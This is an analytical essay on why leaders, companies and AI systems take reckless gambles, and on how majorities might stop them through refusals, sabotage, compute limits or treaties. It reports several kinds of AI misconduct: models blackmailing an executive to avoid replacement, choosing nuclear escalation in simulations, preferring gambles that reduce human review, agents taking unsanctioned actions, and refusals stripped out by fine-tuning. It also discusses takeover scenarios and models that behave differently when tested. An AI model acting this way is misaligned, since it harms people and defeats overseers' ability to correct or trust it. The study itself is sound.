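A leader who is about to be removed from office has little to lose by taking a gamble that will probably fail. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) explains how voters can unintentionally create this incentive. Voters usually know less than their leader about whether a war was sensible, so they judge the leader by its outcome. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is losing a war a reason to continue it, even when well-informed voters would want to stop, because stopping would mean certain removal.

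In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) find that the incentive exists even when voters know as much as the leader. In their model, the outcome of a conflict is a number between 0 and 1. A better outcome makes each supporter more likely to back the leader, who needs a majority to stay in office. With 200 supporters, their formula gives the leader an 8% chance of staying in office if the outcome is 0.4, and a 92% chance if it is 0.6.

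A leader heading for an outcome of 0.4 might find a gamble with a two-thirds chance of 0.6 and a one-third chance of total defeat. The gamble leaves the country's average outcome at 0.4 but raises the leader's chance of survival from 8% to 61%. Even a one-third chance of 0.6, which would halve the country's average outcome, would give the leader a 31% chance of survival. A leader already heading for 0.6 has almost no reason to gamble.

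Their historical case is Germany's decision in January 1917 to let submarines sink merchant ships without warning. By then Germany's leaders no longer expected to win the war by other means. They refused to offer workers political reform, and believed the old order would fall without the spoils of victory. They also knew the campaign would probably bring the United States into the war. When the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked him where Germany would be by autumn if it did not use its submarines. Britain's leaders also knew about the danger, but preferred to face it rather than offer terms that Germany's leaders could accept. The United States entered the war in April.

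Goemans and Fey picked this case themselves and accept that it cannot replace a test on many wars. In *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025) use a different model and reach a similar conclusion, that democratic leaders generally avoid disputes with other states but gamble when their risk of removal is high.

If this account of 1917 is right, Germany's leaders already understood the danger, so an AI adviser would not have prevented the decision by explaining it. An obedient AI would have helped them search for better long shots. It might have behaved differently if its principal had been the German state rather than its leaders, because the gamble was much better for the leaders than for the country. The definition of intent alignment doesn't specify who the principal is, and in practice it will often be whoever gives the orders.

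### People who cannot pay for the harm they cause

Suppose a company owns assets worth $1 billion. It is considering a project that would earn $100 million but has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The average damage is $500 million, five times the profit. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its average loss is only $10 million, and its owners gain on average from going ahead. If the company owned $50 billion, its average loss would be $500 million, and it would drop the project.

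Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if a court could not collect damages from them. In ordinary accidents, this mostly describes poor people and thinly financed companies. In a disaster that kills everyone, it describes everyone, because nobody would be left to award damages or receive them. The owners might still refuse to risk one because they want to live, but they would have no financial reason to refuse.

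Leaders can also shift the harm from their recklessness onto their followers. *Leaders of war* models groups that fight over natural resources, in which some leaders take the gains from war while losing little themselves, and others bear more than their share of the losses. Small groups, little migration and frequent contact between groups favoured the exploitative leaders. The model is about evolution, so little of it applies directly to presidents or chief executives, but it does suggest that competition between groups will not reliably remove leaders who risk their followers' lives.

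An intent-aligned AI would not correct either problem. If its principal wants profit and ignores damage to others, the AI will look for profitable projects whose damage falls on others, and it will probably be better at finding them than the principal's human staff.

### The most optimistic actor decides

People can also cause a disaster while trying to serve the common good. In 1859, the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported one or two dozen rabbits for hunting and reportedly said they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, and it did not matter how many of them decided against it.

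Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations like this, in which any one of several actors can go ahead without the others. Suppose a project is harmful, and each of N actors independently has a chance p of mistakenly thinking it is good. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 actors each have an independent 5% chance of misjudging the project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. In one of the paper's imagined cases, 20 countries can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide not to, and the twentieth does it anyway.

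An actor can correct for the curse by asking what its estimate would mean if everyone else had decided against the project. The most favourable of 20 estimates is probably too favourable, so the actor should wait for stronger evidence than it would need if it were deciding alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much stronger for a case where the values of projects and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1. Four actors should each go ahead only if they estimate the value at more than 1. For a project whose true value is −1, this reduces the chance that somebody acts from about 50% to 9%. But the extra caution blocks some good projects. A project worth 0.5 would go ahead 77% of the time instead of 99%.

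*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore objects to the claim that the curse affects any group of well-meaning actors, because the main result depends on actors not being fully rational. Real people seem to correct for the curse only partly. *It Only Takes One* reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. Participants often acted when the expected benefit was only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They were also more cautious because they wanted to avoid sole responsibility for a bad result. The 64% figure applies to people who act on every favourable estimate, so the true chance may often be lower.

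AI advice could do more good here than it could for a desperate leader, because these people would want to know if they were wrong. An AI could improve their estimates and remind them that 19 others had looked at the same project and declined. If all 20 relied on the same AI, and it was wrong 5% of the time, someone would act wrongly in 5% of cases instead of 64%. But when it was wrong, nobody would be left to object. Requiring unanimous consent has its own problem, because if each actor wrongly rejects a good project 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 blocks it.

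### Herd's scenario

Obedient AI may also increase the number of people who are able to gamble. Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that this could be disastrous even if alignment works:

1. The first AI systems with general human-level abilities will probably follow orders, since the people in charge of building them like power, and since obedience seems easier to achieve than good values.
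2. If AI improves fairly slowly, nobody will carry out a "pivotal act", meaning one that stops everyone else from building such systems. An attempt might fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try.
3. More and more people will therefore control AI that can improve itself.
4. Eventually one of them will tell an AI to hide, improve itself and take over. Whoever moves first will probably win, which gives the others a reason to move before that happens.

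Nuclear weapons offer some reassurance, because nine countries have them and we have survived so far. Herd accepts this comparison for a small number of AI systems under a few governments, but does not expect the peace to last indefinitely. The risk grows with the number of holders. If each holder has a 1% chance of attacking in any year, nine holders have about a 40% chance of getting through ten years without an attack, while a hundred have about a 37% chance of getting through just one.

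One commenter sees a conflict between the second and fourth steps. If the first attacker can win for good, a pivotal act must be possible, since the attack would be one. If a pivotal act is too hard, the attacker cannot stop others from building new AI and displacing it. The reply was that a pivotal act could be possible but very bloody, so responsible people might put it off and the worst actor might finally do it. The argument then holds only for attacks that are feasible but too terrible for most people to attempt, which makes it an argument about recklessness.

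Others doubt that attackers have such an advantage. One reader thought biotechnology came closest to Herd's description, but saw no reason to expect the same in every other field. Another pointed out that everyone involved would have superhuman advice. If a struggle for control would probably end in disaster and cooperation would be better for everyone, the AI systems would presumably tell their principals so.

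That last reply is convincing in the case of leaders who can expect a tolerable future under a deal. It is much less convincing for leaders like those in Berlin in 1917, whose best chance of staying in power was a gamble that was bad for the country. After the discussion, Herd thought none of the suggestions solved the problem. His remaining hope is that the first leaders to consult a superhuman AI will see the danger, agree to stop further development and share the benefits widely enough to persuade other governments to join them.

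### Nielsen's argument about power

People with no wish to rule the world could also be dangerous. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic problem is the power that superintelligent AI would provide, whether people or machines use it. He worries about "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple technologies that could kill most or all of humanity. Nobody knows whether any exist. If they do, an AI that greatly speeds up science could find them, and an obedient AI could help people use them.

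His example of who might do so is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders eventually wanted to bring about the end of the world. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and police raids found enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill millions. Its attacks killed dozens of people. The leaders wanted to cause a far larger disaster but lacked the competence, which AI could supply.

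The usual reply is that institutions will deal with such dangers as they appear. Companies can screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, police can watch suspicious groups, and defenders will have AI too. Nielsen agrees that this approach has worked for thousands of inventions and expects it to keep working for a while, but he doubts that institutions can keep up if AI makes discoveries much faster. He compares the problem to fire, which anyone can start for free. He cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion. The comparison also partly supports the usual reply, since people have learned to live with fire, although it took them thousands of years.

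Nielsen also argues that alignment research may increase the danger. Christiano developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The technique made chatbots polite enough to become popular products, and their success drew enormous sums into the race to build more powerful systems. Nielsen thinks companies will pay for this kind of safety anyway, so people who want to help should work on governance and on defences outside the companies.

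The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes replied that if a single AI ends up dominating the world, aligning it is the goal. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only one part of making the world safe, and one that already attracts plenty of money. His point about power is strong and applies directly to reckless people with obedient AI. His case against alignment work is weaker, because it depends on how much that work speeds up AI and how much it reduces the risk of losing control, and he estimates neither. He calls the question complicated and says he hopes he is wrong.

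### Whether an obedient AI must respect mistakes

Some reckless orders are mistakes by the principal's own standards. A president might order an attack in a panic and regret it an hour later. Wei Dai and Christiano disagreed about how an aligned AI should handle mistakes in general.

Their dispute was about corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI accepts correction and leaves people in control. Dai argued that a corrigible AI would defer to its user even when the user was mistaken, and that an unaligned AI could exploit those mistakes. Like the chess player in his earlier comparison, the user could avoid this only by handing the decisions to a machine.

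Christiano replied that he meant an AI that handles broad requests, such as making money for the user while keeping the user in control of it, and not one that carries out every foolish instruction. Dai found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's earlier writing, in which an AI would help with narrow tasks such as scheduling an appointment. He suspected that Christiano was using narrow preferences to argue that the AI was safe and broad ones to argue that it was competitive. Christiano said that the narrow methods were only steps in training, and that the finished AI would learn from a smarter system.

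He also explained that by "preferences" he meant preferences on reflection, which are roughly what a person would want after thinking the matter through under ideal conditions. For example, people may be unable to tell whether they are really in control of a situation, but they still want to be. An AI that serves this preference has to keep them in control in a sense they would accept on reflection, not just make them feel in control.

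Dai saw a problem with this too. If a user tried to switch off an AI, and the AI concluded that on reflection the user would want it to keep running, it would resist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had introduced the idea of corrigibility to prevent such resistance. Christiano agreed that serving someone's reflective preferences does not guarantee corrigibility, and that developers might want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a safeguard. Dai added that the AI would also have to learn the right way to reflect, and reflect on behalf of the right person. Christiano thought the main danger was that the AI would not be trying to do the right thing at all.

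An AI that followed its principal's preferences on reflection could prevent some kinds of recklessness. It could delay the panicking president's attack, and it could hold back an optimist who would change course on learning that nineteen others had declined. It would not hold back a leader who, even after calm reflection, still preferred a small chance of keeping power to a certainty of losing it. It could even act more boldly than its principal would, if the principal was more timid than they would want to be. The principal also needs a way to overrule the AI when it is wrong about what they would want, and a reckless principal could use this to overrule it when it is right.

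### AI that refuses reckless orders

A developer could instead train its AI to refuse certain orders whatever the principal wants. People already provide this kind of check. In October 1918, with the war lost, German admirals planned a final battle against the British fleet, but many of their sailors refused orders to sail that an obedient AI would have followed.

As Nielsen notes, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already refuse some dangerous requests, with some success. Refusing to help design a pandemic virus is relatively simple, because almost nobody has a good reason to ask. Recklessness is much harder to define. The AI would have to estimate the risk, work out who else it affects and judge whether they would accept it. Testing a vaccine or cooling the planet might be reckless or prudent, depending on the details. A reckless person could also split a project into steps that each look harmless.

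Even an AI with good judgment could often refuse acceptable orders. Suppose 10 out of every 10,000 orders are reckless, and the AI classifies 99% of orders correctly. It would refuse about 10 reckless orders and 100 acceptable ones. Users could appeal to a human reviewer, but then the reviewer would decide how much risk users may take. Users lose some control either to the AI or to whoever writes and applies its rules, and some will not accept this. Nielsen thinks national militaries, many open-source groups and people who prize the search for truth would reject the limits in consumer products.

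Refusal also fails if one developer sells an equally capable AI that doesn't refuse. That developer might have only 1% of all customers, but those customers would include nearly everyone whose orders the other systems had refused. The formula for the unilateralist's curse applies again. If each of 20 developers independently has a 5% chance of deciding that refusals do more harm than good, there is a 64% chance that at least one drops them.

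Users can sometimes remove an AI's refusals. Nielsen cites a 2023 study by Kevin Esvelt and others, in which a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model much more helpful for producing pandemic agents. A commenter on Herd's post raised the same problem for AI with good values. If anyone can turn it into a merely obedient system without making it much less capable, its values protect the world only as long as the people who control it want to keep them.

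If AI systems without refusals lag a year behind the best systems, refusals could still give institutions a year to prepare for whatever the best systems make possible, such as by screening orders for dangerous genetic material. But a government or company that trains its own frontier AI doesn't face this delay, because its leaders can leave the refusals out of the version they use. Limits on who may hold such AI would have to cover them too.

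## Whether AI systems gamble, threaten and deplete in experiments

The arguments above are mostly about hypothetical AI systems. Since 2024, researchers have tested how real language models behave in situations where blackmail, nuclear escalation, overfishing or gambling might be advantageous.

### Blackmail

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* (excerpted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026), a study of models working as agents inside a company. In one test, a model faced replacement and had an opportunity to blackmail an executive. Models from every major developer in the study showed some willingness to do serious harm when they had enough autonomy and something stood in the way of their goals. The harm included blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic concluded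 that the models had reasoned their way to these actions and were not simply confused. It knew of no similar case outside experiments.

A model that expects to be replaced has little to lose, which was one of the two things that made threats worthwhile in Nash's theory. The main doubt about the result is that the experimenters supplied the motive, the means and the deadline. The test shows that models can find and use a threat under pressure, but not how often they would face such pressure in ordinary work, or whether they would look for threats without it.

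### Simulated nuclear crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model each govern a fictional country for 14 simulated days. The copies could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. Their instructions said that these actions would have real consequences, and did not mention a simulation. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios.

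Four of the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly to make them less harmful. Two of them, GPT-4 and Claude 2, never took a nuclear action. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of the four, at 0.21% of its actions in the scenario that began without a conflict. Each simulation contained hundreds of actions, so this rate amounts to 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation.

The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, lacked this training. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, or roughly 20 per simulation, and it once justified an attack with "We have it! Let's use it." The gap suggests that this training suppresses the most violent choices, but models without it are also worse at following instructions, and GPT-4-Base saw less of the simulation's history than the others.

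Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer contests. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model declared what it intended to do and then chose its actual move. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level of violence.

| Model | Used nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear war or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
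|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games, both by accident) |

The accidents came from a rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, so Gemini's was the only deliberate all-out attack. The models had eight ways to make concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and never used them. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other reduced its violence only 25% of the time.

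GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. Without one, it typically went no further than nuclear posturing, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it typically went beyond threatening all-out war, and it won six games out of eight. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline games only about 3% of the time. This resembles the behavior of leaders who gamble because they expect to lose power anyway. However, the scenarios with deadlines also had different plots, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of time pressure.

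The rules rewarded escalation. Whichever side acted more violently gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough gain won the game. All-out war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. A model that was only trying to win would escalate under these rules, even if it would not do so in a real crisis. The 21 games are also too few to rule out rare behaviour. Claude never chose all-out war in the 14 sides it played, but a model that chose it in 19% of games would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of avoiding it in all 14.

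Models look more restrained when they give advice one question at a time. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, and threats and use together made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

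GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. The results differ partly because Payne's study counted games and the other counted answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of games. GPT-5.2 used them in 64%, so the contest itself probably also made it more likely to use them.

The advice was also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real strategies. The study's main weakness is that multiple-choice questions leave out steps such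 as private talks, and no human experts answered the same questions for comparison.

### Fisheries run by language models

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or the capacity to absorb pollution. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the rules. Five copies of a model each decide privately how much to harvest every month, and they can talk to one another between harvests. If the stock falls below five units, it collapses and nobody can harvest any more.

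Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, the most it can support, and the stock left after each monthly harvest doubles by the next month, up to that limit. If five fishers take 10 tonnes each, they can continue indefinitely. If they take 15 tonnes each, 25 remain, the stock recovers to 50, and trying to take the same amount again empties the lake.

All but the most powerful models in the 2024 study failed to sustain the resource, and even the best survival rate was below 54%. One possible reason is that the models did not foresee the effects of their harvests. The 2025 study describes a remedy for this, which is to tell the models how much everyone can take before next month's stock shrinks. If a model overfishes only when it lacks this reminder, it is overfishing by mistake, unlike the company that empties a lake because it plans to sell its boats.

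A larger limitation is that every copy in a group comes from the same model and depends on the same stock. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the single-model rule in its fishery tests of GPT-4.1 and three other models, so that differences in ability do not affect the results. This control is sensible, but it leaves no group with a patient majority and an impatient minority. GovSim therefore tests whether similar agents can restrain themselves together. To test the unequal patience of the Great Fish War, experimenters would have to let some agents profit from leaving early and see whether the others match their catches, punish them or lose out.

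### Attitudes to gambles

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The study varied the fixed number from 5 to 15 and repeated each offer 50 times to find where a model switched from the gamble to the sure amount. A risk-neutral model switches at about 9.5, because the gamble is worth 10 on average and the offers rise by one token at a time, and a more cautious model switches at a lower number.

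Averaged over different ways of asking the question, GPT-4.1 switched at 7.6, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5. OpenAI's newer models therefore value this gamble at almost exactly its average payoff. An AI that treated its own influence the same way would accept the enormous risks calculated earlier for a risk-neutral actor with a small share.

Some models are more careful on behalf of a person than for themselves:

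| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a person | Choosing for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 9.2 |

Higher stakes also made the leading models more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when a gamble was worth $10 on average, but when the average was $10 million, it would accept a guaranteed sum about 8% lower instead. Claude Sonnet 5 would accept 10% less at the low stakes and 24% less at the high ones. A test with small sums can therefore make a model look bolder than it would be with large ones, at least in hypothetical choices about money.

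One scenario came closer to a gamble for influence. Out of every 100 decisions, the model could make a guaranteed number without human review, or take an even chance of making either 80 or 10 without it. In the sample answers that Mikaelson and colleagues print, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guaranteed 34 because the gamble averaged 45. Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 over the gamble, explaining that human oversight catches errors it might miss. A model's explanation may not be the real reason for its choice, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in this scenario overall, and the other models mostly were not.

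Some models also avoided bad outcomes more firmly when the instructions spelled out the consequences. Rewording the question hardly changed their caution when a low result would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, but small changes in wording had a larger effect when a low result only meant less revenue or fewer trips. This is some evidence that models may treat a clearly stated disaster as a limit, although closing a bridge is much less severe than ruin.

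### How wording and training change the answers

The simple token gamble gave very consistent results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Opus 5 was less consistent. Its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the offers together or one at a time. (The paper's text at one point calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures show the reverse.)

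Other studies found much larger effects in older models. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, collected 11,519 choices from models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same risky choice was worded in terms of either what people would save or what they would lose. Depending on the model, the share of safe choices was 27 to 79 percentage points lower when the wording described losses. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that two older OpenAI models were more cautious than human respondents, and that how cautious they appeared differed between English and Chinese.

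The effect of describing losses matters for threats and races because a model that thinks it is losing might gamble when it otherwise would not. Newer models may be less sensitive to this effect. Mikaelson and colleagues found greater consistency, but they did not study the effect in depth, so the question remains open.

They compared older and newer models from seven families, and in six of them the newer models chose the option with the higher average more often. Better arithmetic does not seem to be the reason, because most of the older models also worked out the average, usually correctly. But the older models more often chose against the average because of the circumstances. Among answers from OpenAI's models that chose the higher average, the share that never addressed the circumstances rose from 35% in GPT-4o to 93% in GPT-5.6.

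The study does not identify which part of training caused this shift. The Claude Opus models show that the shift is not inevitable. Opus 5 stayed more cautious than the others, and its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose. In the scenario about human review, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the certain option came first, so its refusals seem to reflect the wording more than a considered attitude to risk. If training can change a model's attitude to risk unintentionally, developers may also be able to change it on purpose, as Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AI requires.

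All the gambles in this study had even odds, and the worst result was usually a small payoff or none, so we can't infer from them how a model would treat a 1% chance of killing everyone. Mikaelson and colleagues also cite evidence that models' stated preferences do not correlate strongly with their behavior as agents.

### Role play and real dispositions

Several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) got all nine of its models to take part by presenting the decision as a move in an academic game in which only one country has nuclear weapons and wins by launching them. A model that launches may have no objection to nuclear war, or it may just be playing the game well. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned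 in Japanese than in English.

Role play is less reassuring if a model cannot tell a game from reality, or treats them the same. An AI that played a ruthless general while controlling real weapons would still do damage. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken unsanctioned actions on another company's real systems during a test.

A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual to pass, or worse because nobody will get hurt. Suppose a model uses blackmail in 40% of the situations it takes to be fictional and 2% of those it takes to be real, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Experimenters would then measure a rate of about 36%, 18 times the rate in real use. If the two rates were swapped, experimenters would measure about 6% when the rate in real use was 40%. Telling a model that its actions have real consequences,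 as Rivera and colleagues did, helps only if the model believes it.

A model that would escalate in a real crisis might still want to avoid destruction. When GPT-5.2 faced defeat at a deadline, it used nuclear weapons but said it was limiting its strikes to military targets, and it never chose all-out war. That looks more like an actor with little left to lose than one indifferent to destruction. Gemini came closer to indifference when it threatened an opponent's cities and said "we either win together or perish together". But it was playing the leader of a fictional country and may have been bluffing.

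Different rules could help to separate the two. If any all-out attack destroyed both sides, a model that escalated only to win would have no reason to launch one, but a model that considered ruin no worse than defeat might still do so when it was losing. Experimenters could then vary the chance that an attack ends in mutual destruction, and find the largest risk each model accepts when it is ahead, level and behind. If a model accepts high risks only when it is behind, its position probably explains its recklessness, and a better offer might stop it. If it accepts them even when it is comfortably ahead, its values are the more likely cause.

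## Stopping reckless strategies by enforcement

Christiano points out at the end of *The strategy-stealing assumption* that a majority unwilling to copy a minority's strategy can often stop the minority from using it. A scrupulous majority might also keep its share of influence this way. AI systems that refuse reckless orders help stop such strategies, but only where their developers want them to refuse.

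Each of Christiano's 99 human groups can copy a plan alone, but stopping a dangerous plan protects all of them, so each would prefer that another group did the work. Suppose an unaligned AI's project has a 10% chance of destroying everything, and stopping it would use up 0.5% of all resources. Together, the groups would give up half a percentage point of all resources to save nearly 10 points in expectation. A single group that cares only about its own 1% would give up the same half point to save only 0.1 points, so it waits for another group to act. If all 99 contribute equally, each gives up about 0.005 points to save 0.1, so contributing is worthwhile for every group.

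A commenter on *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* preferred copying, and thought that making sure someone builds a good AI product is much more robust than preventing anyone from building a bad one. That seems right when customers choose between products, since the good product takes sales from the bad one. But building a good product doesn't help when a project endangers people who never bought anything from its developer.

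### What stopping requires

A majority that wants to stop a reckless act has to do four things:

- See the act in time. A new data centre takes years to build and shows up on satellite images, whereas someone can copy a stolen model in hours.
- Know who is behind it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on what might happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.
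- Halt it before the harm is final. Police can arrest a poisoner after the first victim, but nobody can recall a virus that has spread around the world.
- Agree to act, or at least leave someone free to act for the rest.

If a majority has an independent 90% chance of managing each of these, its chance of managing all four is only 66%. Some methods require fewer of them. A vaccine works no matter who released the disease, and a state can sabotage a rival's project without anyone's consent.

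### Why punishment fails against an actor with little to lose

Enforcers can deter an act by denial (making it fail) or by punishment (penalizing the actor afterwards). Punishment usually takes fewer resources, because a credible threat may never have to be carried out. But if an AI wants only resources, the worst punishment it can face is losing everything it has.

Suppose the majority takes everything from any actor that tries to seize a larger share and fails. The earlier rule for gambles then sets the odds at which an attempt is worthwhile. For a prize of half of everything:

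| Actor's share if it does not try | Certain, total punishment deters it if its chance of success is below |
|---|---|
| 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 1% | 2% |
| Nothing, because it expects shutdown | No threat of punishment deters it |

If the majority catches only half of those who fail, the limit for the actor with 1% drops to about 1%. Most states and companies are near the top of this table, and the most worrying AI systems are near the bottom.

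Stopping them therefore depends mostly on denial, which has to succeed every time. A defence that blocks 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of letting through at least one in a hundred. To have a 95% chance of blocking all hundred, it can let through only about one attempt in 2,000.

Catching those who fail still helps, even if it deters none of them, because an actor that has been shut down cannot try again. If there are only ten actors and each gets one attempt, the same 99% defence has about a 10% chance of failing at least once. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) adds that an AI expecting deletion or replacement may attack before it is ready. Early attempts might then be clumsy, which would give defenders some practice.

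### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known proposal for denial between states in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals have a reason to act before the project finishes, because every state would be in danger if the bidder lost control of its AI, and the rivals would be at the bidder's mercy if it kept control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

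A state would begin with espionage. It could then use insiders or hackers to quietly sabotage a training run, so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing is probably unnecessary. They want states to publish this sequence of responses so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want states to build large data centres far from cities.

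They also argue that the bidder could not protect itself. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, rivals could recruit insiders or sabotage the construction.

MAIM works without an agreement, so it avoids the hardest of the four requirements. It also relies less on punishment than the nuclear comparison suggests, because even a state that doesn't fear retaliation gets nothing from a project that fails.

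However, the speed of AI research is one of several reasons to doubt that the standoff would be stable. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a project in which AI researchers make progress at ten times the ordinary rate. If a rival needs three months to notice such a project, confirm what it is and disable it, the project will have made two and a half years of ordinary progress by then.

Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. The Stuxnet program, which Hendrycks and colleagues offer as a precedent, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, but Iran went on enriching uranium. If each act of sabotage delays a project by a year and carries a 2% risk of war, ten years of delay carry an 18% risk. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to give states a reason to accept inspections, including by AI systems that would report only whether a facility is breaking the rules.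 They don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

Hendrycks and colleagues say a state can expect sabotage if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. The most alarmed rival therefore decides which projects count as dangerous, as in the unilateralist's curse.

Finally, MAIM needs a target, and an unaligned AI that had already copied itself onto thousands of ordinary computers would have no data centre to disable. Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM works only if dangerous capabilities stay with rational actors, so they want governments to track AI chips and stop smuggling.

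### Limits on computing power

States could instead agree to limit how much computing power anyone uses to train AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would be ineffective, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the pause and, without verification, each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret. Inspection might answer this objection, since it applies to unverified limits. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to track chips, such as software that reports a chip's location, which would help inspectors as well as saboteurs.

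The inspectors would have to be very thorough. Suppose the world has 20 million advanced chips and a dangerous training run needs 200,000 of them. Inspectors who account for 99% of the chips may still have missed the 200,000 needed for one run.

Better methods would also lower the number of chips a dangerous run needs. If that number halves every year, it falls from 200,000 to about 6,000 in five years and to about 200 in ten. Nuclear tests are easier to police than new training methods, because seismometers can detect a test from the other side of the world, while a training method can spread by conversation. Limits on computing power therefore seem more likely to gain several years than to solve the problem permanently, though that might be enough time to develop better defences.

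Export controls use the same chokepoint for a different purpose. On 16 November 2026, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China threatened countermeasures. The rule may slow one competitor, but it doesn't limit American developers, and it could make China less willing to accept a limit that covered both countries.

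### A treaty that an AI enforces

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes a treaty that neither side could break. In the more hopeful of its two endings, the United States has an aligned AI and China has a misaligned one. The two systems negotiate a treaty and design a third, Consensus-1, whose overriding goal is to enforce the terms. No later order or retraining can change that goal. Both countries gradually replace their chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1.

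Such an AI could meet all four requirements. It would run on the machines a violator would need, so it would immediately see the violation and its source and could refuse to continue. The two governments would have to agree only once. One reader of the debate therefore thought that, if people had solved alignment, coordination should be at least as easy as any other strategy that depends on superintelligence.

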